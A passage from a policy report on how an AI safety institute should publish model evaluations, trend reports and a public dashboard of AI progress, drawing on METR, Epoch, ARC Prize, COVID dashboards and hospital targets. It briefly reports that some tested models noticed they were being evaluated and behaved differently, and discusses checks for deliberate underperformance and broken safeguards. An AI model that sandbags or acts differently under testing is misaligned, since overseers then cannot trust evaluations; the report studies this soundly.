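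The doubling time rises by more than half a month because the error affected the end of the trend, where one value has a lot of influence. If a body corrected the horizon but not the doubling time, its most quoted figure would still be wrong.

### Trend reports and evaluations of single models

AISI and CAISI both publish evaluations of single models, which can appear within days of a launch. A trend report takes longer and, on fast-moving subjects, goes out of date quickly. In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled with attacks that required several steps in a row. By May 2026 a version of Mythos Preview had completed both simulated networks that AISI used to test for this. That version was newer than the one AISI had evaluated under the same name in April, and it did better. An evaluation of a single model should therefore state which version the testers used and when.

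A trend report gives readers more context than a single result, which can't show whether progress has been steady or has suddenly jumped. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI partly solves this by comparing the model with the leading closed American ones, so readers can judge its relative capability without having seen any other report. It doesn't show how quickly the gap is changing.

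Single evaluations also attract more dramatic coverage. Computing ran the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, and explained only in the article that AISI had worked under controlled conditions and had given the model explicit instructions and access. The Record, another computer security site, reported that researchers including the security technologist Bruce Schneier thought early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat. AISI's results were accurate, but a reader who saw only headlines would not have learned that the simulated networks were small and had no defenders.

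AISI's evaluation of 1 December 2026 shows that a single test can produce alarming results and still measure little. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a research company's network, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help. The Straits Times quoted AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is sound advice about the models' skill, because a test that they pass at once cannot reveal how much harder a task they could manage. A journalist could easily think the floor also applies to real attacks, but the models might succeed less often in those, since AISI had removed the usual safeguards and no human team was defending the network.

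A body needs both kinds of publication, and it can connect them with little extra work. Each single evaluation could include a chart that adds the new model to the existing trend, using the same tasks and limits as before. Every six months, the body could collect these charts into the trend report, add the subjects that no launch had prompted it to update, and explain any change of method. For AISI, biology and safeguards would gain the most, because cyber results already appear often.

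### Borrowing the rules for official statistics

Governments already have ways to publish figures that ministers would like to control. Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics, for example, covers inflation and unemployment figures. AISI's test results are not official statistics, but departments can voluntarily apply the code to other data. Four of its practices would help AISI publish its results.

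Statisticians normally announce an exact publication date at least four weeks ahead, so that nobody can delay bad news or time good news for a speech. If AISI had announced a date for its second Trends Report, it would have had to publish the report then or explain the delay. Fixed dates would also remove suspicion about timing. 10 Downing Street announced AISI's letter on the day Burnham used it in Parliament, and the alarming Zero Energy result followed a day later. This may be a coincidence, but outsiders cannot tell. Evaluations of new models cannot have fixed dates because developers move their launches, but the body could commit to a deadline, such as ten working days after launch.

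Everyone should receive the figures at the same time, usually 9.30am. When ministers quote official figures, they should also link to the published source. That rule would have prevented Kendall and Jarvis from using the four-month figure in April until AISI had published it with its method. If the warning was too urgent to wait, AISI could have published a one-page note the same day.

Ministers may see most British government statistics no more than 24 hours early, and the Office for National Statistics ended early access to its own figures in 2017. This rule suits a safety body less well. If a model can break into hospital networks, the health secretary should know immediately, even if publication is weeks away. AISI could tell ministers about urgent results at once but show them the final text only a day ahead, without letting them edit it. It would publish a list of the people who saw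 the text early. Security officials would need more than a day to check for dangerous details, and their names could go on the same list.

The code also requires producers to explain revisions and corrections, including their size and cause. AISI could keep a public log of each change to a main figure, similar to the table of doubling times above but with reasons. Statisticians label some new series "official statistics in development" to warn that the method may still change. That label would suit time horizons, since AISI's longest task takes a person only 12 hours and the newest models are already too capable for the test to measure well.

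These rules would slow AISI down and take up staff time. A body with 100 technical staff can probably follow them for one regular report and three or four main figures, but it should not apply them to every research post.

### Whether the report also promotes the government

Critics can point to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which lists highlighting AISI's "world-leading technical work" among the reasons for publishing and says the findings would give the public visible proof of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. The people who produce the evidence also work closely with those who use it. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, splits her time between AISI and No 10 and reports directly to the Prime Minister as his AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). In the press release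 for the Trends Report, she called the report the most robust public evidence from any government body so far.

The press release is stronger evidence for the criticism than the report is. AISI began its summary with the rapid growth of capabilities, whereas the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology began its account of the findings with "huge strides" in safeguards, including a 40-fold improvement between model generations. That figure came from AISI's comparison of two systems on one kind of misuse. AISI also found that progress was uneven, and it broke the safeguards of every system it tested. The department mentioned that every system remained vulnerable, but only after describing the improvements.

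The department also announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". AISI had claimed only that it detected no signs of models deliberately underperforming in more than 2,700 records of past tests. In a few cases models had noticed that they were being tested and had acted differently, and AISI warned that its monitoring might have missed some deception. The department had turned AISI's failure to detect a behaviour into a claim that the behaviour had not occurred. Some of the department's wording then reached readers as news, because Computer Weekly repeated a passage about the government's investment in AI science almost word for word.

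Promotion does not make the measurements wrong. AISI published results that embarrassed developers with whom the government wanted good relations, and it stated the limits of its tests at length. Publicity also reaches people who would not read a technical appendix. In December 2025 the department stressed progress on safety, but four months later ministers who wanted businesses to improve their defences cited the most alarming doubling time available. Ministers may therefore emphasise whichever findings support their current policy, and people who read only the press releases will not see what they left out.

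The statistics code offers a remedy by keeping political statements separate from the figures. AISI would publish its report with its own summary at 9.30, and the department would issue its press release later, with a link to the report. An outside statistician could then check every claim in the press release against the report and publish any differences. For the Trends Report, that check would have caught both the "up to 10 years" error and the claim about spontaneous behaviour.

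## Building a public dashboard of AI progress

Between trend reports, a dashboard can show readers the current state of AI progress on a single page. Each indicator is a single measured quantity with a fixed definition, source and rule for updating. Several research organisations already run AI dashboards, but no government appears to run one for the capabilities of frontier models. The nearest British equivalent is AISI's Trends Report, whose figures date from 2025. A safety body can take much of the data from outside sources and focus its own effort on the measurements that a government can make best.

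### Starting with the reader's question

Dashboard builders are often tempted to start with the data they already have. In *Features Constituting Actionable COVID-19 Dashboards*, Ivanković, Barbazza and colleagues (2021) examined 158 public dashboards from 53 countries as they stood in July 2020. Only 20 stated both their purpose and their intended audience. Most reported cases and deaths, but only three gave a doubling rate, so readers usually had to work out from a chart whether an outbreak was speeding up. An AI dashboard could easily repeat this mistake by relying on test scores, which are plentiful but which few legislators have asked for.

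Legislators and officials are likely to ask whether AI is progressing faster than last year, whether a model has passed a stated threshold, and which domain has advanced. To answer the first question, the body needs to measure gains over two equal periods on the same scale.

The body has to write down each threshold, including its test conditions, before any model reaches it, because a body that picks thresholds afterwards can make any quarter look calm or alarming. One threshold might be "completes the 20-hour simulated network attack in at least 5 of 10 attempts, with no human help and no defenders". The dashboard then only needs to show whether a model has reached the threshold and when.

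Comparing domains is harder, because ten points on a biology test and ten points on a cyber test may represent very different amounts of progress. The body can convert both gains into months of ordinary progress. Suppose the length of cyber tasks that models can handle normally doubles every five months, and a new model can handle tasks four times as long as the best model could three months ago. Two doublings would normally take ten months, so cyber has made ten months' progress in three. If a biology score normally rises two points a month and has risen four points in the same three months, biology has made only two months' progress.

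Readers cannot judge the danger from capability alone. They also need to know whether safeguards have improved, how often AI systems cause harm, how widely people use them, and how soon anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best.

### What a government can measure better than outsiders

The case for government measurement is clearest for safeguards. Judging whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a chemical weapon requires specialists who know how such weapons work, and many of them work for governments. Outsiders can sometimes get access to a model similar to a government's, but on the developer's terms. METR (2026) received a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails, but signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. AISI also depends on voluntary agreements, so a dashboard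 should state beside each result whether the developer could change or block it.

Governments can count incidents better if a law makes companies report them. Stanford University's AI Index has to rely on two public databases, which contained 233 reports for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. Some of that 55 per cent rise may come from people paying more attention to AI. A simple count also gives a fraudulent advertisement the same weight as an attack by hundreds of AI agents. A reporting law with fixed definitions and grades of severity would fix much of this.

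National statistics offices are well placed to measure AI use because they already survey random samples of businesses and households. AI developers know how many customers they have, but not how many firms use no AI.

Outsiders are better placed to measure general capability. Universities and research organisations already run hundreds of tests on public models, and a safety body would waste staff time by repeating them. How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the subject. Anyone can measure the gap in mathematics by downloading an open model and comparing it with a closed one, but the best tests for cyberattacks are private, and AISI has some of them.

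### Trackers that already exist

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests that people run on many models, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have taken all 41, so Epoch works out how difficult each benchmark is from the models that have taken several. It then fits a curve to each benchmark. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model with capability C is

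score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals D should score 50 per cent. If s is 0.2, a model 10 points below D should score about 12 per cent and one 10 points above it about 88 per cent. Outside that 20-point range, the benchmark does little to distinguish models of different capability.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. In September 2026, Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra listed its score as 167. That is a gain of 17 points in the 13 months since GPT-5, or about 16 points a year, only slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimated for the whole period since September 2024. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time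 horizon. If that still holds, 17 points is 3.4 doublings, or one every 3.8 months.

Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so an old model's score can change slightly even though nobody has retested it. The index leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results and may give a low score to a model that excels in one narrow field. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper that describes the method, and some of its safety researchers helped write it. Epoch fully controls the index and has published the code, so sceptics can check for favouritism.

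METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows the 50 and 80 per cent horizons of public models on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each task six times, and a full evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. It does not promise to cover every model. A copy from early September 2026 had last been updated on 8 May and listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon. A reader who assumed the chart was complete would have thought that progress had paused over the summer. The 8 May update also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

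METR published new results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes them as getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks with checkable answers, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful. A dashboard that included only checkable tasks would not show that weakness.

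Stanford's AI Index has appeared since 2017 and covers a wide range of subjects, including adoption, governance and public policy. Its 2026 edition reports that fewer than 25 points separated the top four models in one public ranking by human voters, compared with 97 in 2023. The index provides useful context once a year but is too slow for readers who need to know what happened last month. It also has much less data on safety than on capability because companies publish less safety data.

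The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes charts of AI investment, research, jobs and incidents through its AI Policy Observatory, with incidents drawn from news reports. In 2025 it also introduced AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI against human abilities on nine five-level scales, such as language, creativity and manipulation of objects. A minister can understand "level 3 of 5" without knowing any benchmark, but experts have to make each rating, and a model can improve a great deal without reaching the next level. The indicators are therefore a poor guide to whether progress has sped up since last year.

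### Proposals for a government tracker

In early 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, responded to a White House request for ideas with *Benchmarks Matter*, which proposed a federal AI benchmarking hub inside NIST or another agency. The hub would coordinate testing across government, maintain a set of important benchmarks, and publish regular scientific reports for policymakers. It would work with outside organisations instead of building every test itself.

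ARC Prize makes benchmarks, so it would probably gain from such a partnership. Its plan is still sensible, because every tracker above struggles to maintain a set of tests. But the plan is for a regular report rather than a dashboard, and ARC Prize's main audience was policymakers.

CAISI has since begun to develop tests with outside partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which CAISI produced with the company Scale AI. It contains 600 questions about ordinary chemistry that could also be used to cause harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were typically about 50 per cent accurate, while the best reached about 67 per cent. In most cases models answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. A dashboard could include this result in a safeguards panel, because a rise in accuracy is worrying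 only if models do not also learn when to refuse.

### What made COVID-19 dashboards usable

Ivanković and colleagues also tried to identify what separated useful dashboards from the rest. A panel of 17 researchers in health data scored each one from 1 to 5 for how well it could support decisions, discussed their reasons, and scored them again. They agreed on seven features that the best 20 had in common:

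- a known audience and purpose
- a small number of indicators in a sensible order
- clear sources and methods
- trends shown beside policy decisions
- local figures
- figures for different groups of people
- short explanations of what a trend means

About a quarter of the dashboards gave no source for their data, and almost half had no text explaining the data's quality or meaning. The average dashboard covered about five themes, which the researchers considered manageable.

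Most of these features would work for AI with small changes. "Local" can mean the reader's line of work, so a hospital manager could choose to see results on medical advice and on attacks against old computer systems. The groups of people could be novices and experts, because a model that helps a novice make a weapon poses a different problem from one that saves an expert an hour of work.

Dashboards can easily leave out policy decisions. *Development and Actionability of the Dutch COVID-19 Dashboard* reports how two researchers rated the Dutch government's dashboard of December 2020 on the same features. Both gave it full marks for sources and methods but found that it didn't link trends to policy. They also thought its jargon limited its use by the public. On an AI dashboard, the body could mark the date a reporting law took effect on the chart of incidents. Readers could then see that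 a jump in reports might come from the new law, though they might also wrongly take a fall in incidents just after it as proof that the law worked.

This evidence is seriously limited because the panel judged whether dashboards looked useful without asking the people who used them. The study doesn't show whether the 20 best dashboards changed any decisions. A safety body should use the seven features as a checklist, then watch several readers try to answer a question with the dashboard. For the checklist, it can copy the scale in *Exploring Changes to the Actionability of COVID-19 Dashboards*, a Canadian study that rated each feature as present, somewhat present or not present.

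### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, similar to small video games, whose rules the player must discover by playing. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. On 3 September ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

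The difference came from the harness, or scaffold. ARC Prize obtained 62.7 per cent with its Standard harness, which does not favour any company. It obtained 99.9 per cent with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, while ARC Prize treated 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models.

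A dashboard that put 99.9 beside Opus 5's 30.16 would show a gain of almost 70 points in six weeks. The gain on a comparable basis was about 33 points, and the other 37 came from the choice of harness. To avoid this error, the body can define each indicator by its test, version, harness and computing limit, and start a new line if any of these changes.

The dashboard should still show the higher score, 99.9, for officials who want to know what a customer with good tools can do today. The score of 62.7 is the one to use for judging whether progress has sped up, so the body could plot it on the main line and add a hollow marker at 99.9 labelled "with OpenAI's own tools". It should also test Opus 5 with tools that Anthropic considers suitable, or readers will see only one company's model at its best.

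### A test that lasted 14 months

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology site QbitAI. A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that their results no longer show which is better.

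The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version, with 43 problems in the tier, after correcting errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 58 per cent on the original. The real effect was probably much smaller, but a straight line from 5 to 97.6 would still mix progress in AI with corrections to the test. A dashboard should show a break in June 2026, and the body should rerun a few older models on the new version to show how much the corrections changed their scores.

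FrontierMath also gives a rough idea of when to start building a replacement. Scores usually rise slowly near 0, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100, so it helps to convert a score p into its log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, a score of 5 per cent is −2.94 and 97.6 per cent is 3.71. That is a rise of 6.65 over 14 months, or about 0.475 a month. At that rate, a score would rise from 50 to 90 per cent in about four and a half months and from 25 to 90 per cent in about seven. These estimates assume steady progress and ignore the change of version, so they are only planning figures.

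Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual life of a benchmark at one to three years, so every indicator needs a retirement rule from its first day. AISI's Zero Energy test took five months to build. At that pace, a body that starts on a replacement when the best model scores 50 per cent would be slightly late, but starting at 25 per cent leaves about two months to spare. The body can retire the old test when models from two companies pass 90 per cent, which guards against one lucky result. It can also run the old and new tests together for at least one quarter.

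A saturated test should stay on the page in a greyed-out panel with the date it was retired. If it disappears, readers may suspect that the body dropped an embarrassing result.

### What to print beside each number

GPT-5's 50 per cent time horizon of about two and a quarter hours describes its average success across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who repeatedly gives it the same two-hour job may therefore see it succeed every time, or fail every time. A sentence under the chart can explain this to people who read the definition quickly and may otherwise assume an even chance at every task.

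Each figure also needs two dates, one for when it was measured and one for when someone last checked that it was still current. Readers can then tell whether a figure is unchanged because there was nothing new to report that quarter or because nobody has maintained the page. The plausible range should appear beside the figure in the same type size, because a range in a footnote will be lost when someone takes a screenshot of the figure.

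Old versions should remain available because they may be impossible to recreate. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available to test, and the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the software that runs them. The earlier version is the only record for the other 19, and METR still offers it beside the new one. An index like Epoch's changes with each refit, so a safety body should save a dated copy every month.

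Downloadable data lets outsiders find problems that the publisher missed. METR publishes its data and code, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed time horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

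This matters for judging whether progress has sped up. Some of the apparent growth while models were crossing that range required little improvement in ability. If horizons have kept doubling at the same rate since then, the underlying ability has probably been growing faster than before, but a dashboard with only the doubling time would show no change.

### A specification with eight indicators

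The table lists eight indicators for a British dashboard. It gives public figures for three of them, and the government would have to measure or collect the other five.

| Indicator | Definition | Source and timing | Latest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Highest Epoch Capabilities Index of any public model | Epoch AI, after each major launch | 167 in September 2026; 150 in August 2025 |
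| Cyber capability | Length of task the best model completes 80% of the time, with a fixed computing limit | AISI, within ten working days of a launch | To be filled |
| Thresholds passed | Listed thresholds that any model has met, with dates | AISI, with each evaluation | To be filled |
| Safeguards | Median hours that expert testers need to break leading models' safeguards against biological misuse | AISI, every six months | To be filled |
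| Serious incidents | Reported events that harmed outsiders or nearly did, by severity | Office that receives companies' reports, quarterly | To be filled |
| Use | Share of businesses that used AI in the past month | National statistics office, quarterly | To be filled |
| Open-model lag | Age of the closed models that the best open models match on cyber tasks | AISI, quarterly | 4–7 months in July 2026; 6–10 months through most of 2025 |
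| Research automation | Share of research tasks needing 2–4 hours of human work that agents complete alone | Developers, with checks by AISI, quarterly | 46% at OpenAI in October 2026; 23% in March |

The general capability row would carry a note that Epoch may revise both values. The research row needs a stronger warning, because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports the company's estimates of its own products. It also covers only OpenAI, so the dashboard should leave the other companies' entries blank until they report.

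The open-model figures come from the AI Security Institute, which compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. A full entry might read:

> **Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.** AISI measured this in July 2026. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The figure means that two recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. It does not cover biology, persuasion or general office work. Last checked: 1 December 2026. Next measurement: January 2027. [Download the data] [See earlier versions]

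The lag between open and closed models has shortened from six to ten months to four to seven, but the gap in ability may not have narrowed. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the older lag meant that closed models could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as open models could, and the current lag means 1.8 to 2.8 times. However, AISI's newest results were above that trend. If the doubling time has fallen to three months, the current lag means 2.5 to 5 times, and the gap is no narrower than before. The body should therefore print the doubling time beside the lag.

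Above the eight indicators, the page needs two or three sentences that answer the main questions. They would have to report a disagreement about speed. Epoch's index shows public models improving only slightly faster than their average rate since late 2024. METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The possible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate covers one company and includes unreleased models, so both findings may be right. If they are, Epoch's index should start to climb faster as those models reach the public, and readers could use a dashboard to check whether it does.

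### Objections to a public dashboard

Developers may train their models to do well on whatever benchmarks the government displays. Epoch warns that companies can already do this with public benchmarks, and there is some evidence that makers of open models do it more aggressively, which would make those models' lag behind closed models look shorter than it is. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that DualChem's data is held out, so models should never have seen it.

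Test questions are hard to keep secret because a closed model normally runs on its developer's computers, so every question has to be sent there. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that keep no data. A safety body should require the same of developers in its agreements with them. It can also release a small sample of questions and keep an equally difficult set private. If a model scores 80 per cent on the public sample and 60 per cent on the private set, its developer has probably trained on the sample or something very like it.

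Others object that a single index hides disagreement. Jack Clark, who helped to create the AI Index and was then at OpenAI, described a facial recognition system that works well overall but badly for one group of people. "If you have a single metric," he warned in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), "you're likely to get something wrong". The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* accepts that benchmarks can usually rank models, but argues that they cannot show how much better one model is than another, because a small rise in score may represent a huge gain in real ability or almost none. If so, the slope of an index cannot show whether progress is accelerating.

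Ramez Naam, a technology writer, similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's data partly supports him. By May 2026 the best models had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks, yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour tasks. METR has long acknowledged that its tasks are tidier than real work and need less background knowledge. But the agents' success rate on OpenAI's tasks had doubled since March, so AI is also improving rapidly at real work, from a lower starting point.

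These critics are right that an index should not stand alone. The specification above therefore puts a benchmark index next to a measure of real work, so that readers can see when the two diverge. Averages of real work also need care because they can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If the body has room for only one number, it should choose a threshold with a date, which does not depend on how a scale is spaced.

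The last objection is that a public page helps rivals or encourages a race. Anthropic used its right to remove confidential material from METR's study because the material might speed up other developers. METR said this removed most of the evidence it found most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than it should. Anthropic may have had good reason to protect details of how it trains models, but a score for a model already on sale gives competitors much less than those details would, since they can buy access and test the model themselves. The body can wait until launch to publish scores for unreleased models. OpenAI has even argued that laboratories should have to publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up their research, although it also has a commercial interest in figures that show its researchers relying on its products.

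The worry that a dashboard would fuel a race is more convincing. ARC Prize promotes benchmarks partly because they "accelerate progress toward AGI", meaning AI with abilities as general as a person's. A government ranking could give companies another reason to compete, and a chart of a shrinking lead could give politicians a reason to relax safety rules. But companies already advertise their scores on launch day, so a dashboard would probably add little to the competition over capability. The body can reduce the risk further by showing on the front page when a threshold was passed, but naming the model only in the downloadable data. It could still name on the front page the models whose safeguards took testers longest to break, because most people would welcome competition over safeguards.

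## Publishing a dashboard of the body's own goals

A safety body can also publish a dashboard about itself, showing what it promised to do, by when, and whether it did. The British government gave AISI £240 million in its 2025 spending review, and legislators have few ways to judge what that money buys. If AISI publishes its goals in advance, legislators can see its failures as well as its successes. Published goals also help staff decide what to do first when a committee's request and a model launch fall in the same week.

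Suppose AISI tests whether a chatbot's safeguards stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon. The tests are an activity, and the report AISI sends the developer is an output. If the developer then fixes a weakness described in the report, or a minister makes a better decision because of it, that is an outcome. AISI controls its activities almost completely but its outcomes only partly, and the developer might have found the weakness without help. Activities are therefore the easiest to promise and count, but a body could run 500 tests without making anyone safer.

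### Fifty actions and one percentage

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains 50 recommendations on computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The government committed to acting on all 50, according to the OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026).

A year later the government launched a dashboard of its progress, built by No 10's data science team. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reports that the dashboard put completion at 76 per cent. This matches the UK government's one-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), which counts 38 of 50 actions as complete, with each action adding two percentage points whatever its size.

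It is less clear what an action has to achieve to count as met. Ministers wrote that they had "met our commitments against" 38 actions, which could mean anything from publishing a plan to finishing the work. For example, the UK government's infographic, released with the dashboard, put public computing capacity at 21 exaFLOPs (a measure of computing speed) in 2025, up from 2 the year before, with a target of 420 for 2030. An official could mark the action to expand capacity as met because a funded plan exists, or as 5 per cent complete because 21 is a twentieth of 420. A dashboard should therefore show the test for "met" beside each action.

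The percentage would also change if large actions counted for more:

weighted completion = total weight of the actions met / total weight of all actions

Suppose 10 of the 50 actions are large and count five times as much as the others. The total weight is 10 × 5 + 40 = 90. If all 10 large actions are among the 38 completed, completion is (50 + 28)/90, or 87 per cent. If only four are, it is (20 + 34)/90, or 60 per cent, and if none are, it is 38/90, or 42 per cent. Weighting is only a partial solution, because the officials who choose the weights could favour the actions they have finished. For the few largest actions, showing the quantity itself, such as 21 of 420, is better.

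Outside assessments of the plan were mixed. *AI Report Card Update!* (Davé, 2026), written for the law firm Lewis Silkin, called 38 out of 50 "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus". It found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation and had not begun to reform the rules on text and data mining, which govern copying material for analysis by software. MLex's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan three-quarters complete, tech minister says* (2026) reported that, the day before the dashboard's launch, it was unclear whether the government counted any of the requirements for regulators as complete.

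In *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), the technology industry's trade association, techUK, welcomed the progress but noted that many of the actions closest to real-world impact were still under way, including taking pilot projects nationwide and helping small businesses adopt AI. It also pointed to government research from the same week, which showed that businesses were adopting AI cautiously and unevenly. techUK's members sell technology and would gain from faster adoption, but the criticism is fair. Both assessments relied on the government's own marking of the 50 actions, so neither is an audit.

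At the end of February 2026, the UK government page for the dashboard still listed no update since its launch. In June, Kendall (2026) announced in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* that the government and its partners had delivered 1.7 million AI courses by April, up from the one million in January's report. The goal is to train 10 million workers, but one worker can take several courses. If workers took two each on average, 1.7 million courses would mean 850,000 people, or 8.5 per cent of the goal. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), published in October, covers how businesses use AI and what effect it has, which a count of completed actions cannot measure.

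Britain has also changed its prime minister and reorganised its departments since January. A dashboard meant to outlast a government needs a named official for each action and a dated note whenever responsibility moves.

### Achievements chosen afterwards

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported on its progress since its early months, but it usually chose what to report after the work was done. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) listed its first technical results, its free testing software, an office in San Francisco, a partnership with Canada and a team of more than 30 technical researchers. Hiring that team was an achievement, since the parent department had employed only one AI researcher a year earlier. But readers could not tell whether AISI had hired more or fewer people than it planned.

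*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's director, lists ten achievements from the year. By a rough count, six were activities, such as exercises with national security partners and closer work with developers, and three were outputs, including the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The only one close to an outcome was that AISI had found weaknesses in safeguards and helped to fix them. Beaumont wrote that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens" of vulnerabilities, but he did not say how many the companies had fixed.

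He also gave one item the heading "We tested more frontier AI systems than ever before". His evidence was that AISI had tested more than 30 models since 2023. That running total cannot fall, so AISI could repeat the heading every year, even after a year in which it tested only one model. A yearly count would show whether AISI was testing more models than before.

10 Downing Street set one goal for AISI in advance. On 30 November 2026, it promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Anyone can check whether AISI meets that deadline, but "details" could mean two pages or fifty.

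### Goals that American law requires

In the United States, the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 requires the largest departments to set a few priority goals every two years, each with a target and a named official responsible for it. They must review their progress every quarter and publish it on a government website. Under the same law, if an agency misses one of its other performance goals for three years in a row, the White House budget office must send Congress recommendations, which can include ending the programme.

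Published goals do not guarantee reliable figures. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office examined the priority goals of six agencies and called on them to be more open about the quality of their data. Each department also picks its own priorities, so they may never include the goals of a small testing office inside the Commerce Department.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an outside audit of the Trump administration's AI plan, shows how much the marking standard matters. It checked 103 recommendations against public evidence in August 2026.

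| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The same plan is therefore 7 per cent complete by one standard and 59 per cent by another that includes partial work. The gap between 7 per cent and Britain's 76 per cent is weak evidence of which government did more, because the plans differ and the British government assessed its own progress. The "not publicly verifiable" category is worth copying because it lets an auditor avoid treating secret work as either finished or neglected.

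The Wilson Center found the most progress where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. It counted CAISI's published model evaluations as evidence of a working programme, but found no public record of how other agencies used them. If AISI's only goal were to publish evaluations, its dashboard would also fail to show how they were used.

### What targets did to English hospitals

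English hospitals provide some of the best evidence on what targets do to a public service. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied 2001 to 2005, when the government rated each hospital and ambulance service from zero to three stars, based heavily on a few targets. Managers of badly rated organisations could lose their jobs.

The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by 2004, although more patients came. Ambulance services also reached many more life-threatening cases within the eight-minute target.

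Some of the improvement was false. Ambulance records contained a suspicious number of journeys that took just under eight minutes. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when the government measured emergency waits. Others kept patients in ambulances outside, because the four-hour wait was counted only from when a patient came in. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight as a result over two years.

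Even so, targets can improve outcomes that they do not measure. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) that the four-hour target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their deaths by about 14 per cent. The target also distorted medical decisions, as doctors admitted more patients to hospital partly to meet the deadline.

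A safety body can learn several things from this:

- It should define when each clock starts and stops, and publish the slowest cases as well as the average, so that nobody gains much by moving one case just inside the limit.
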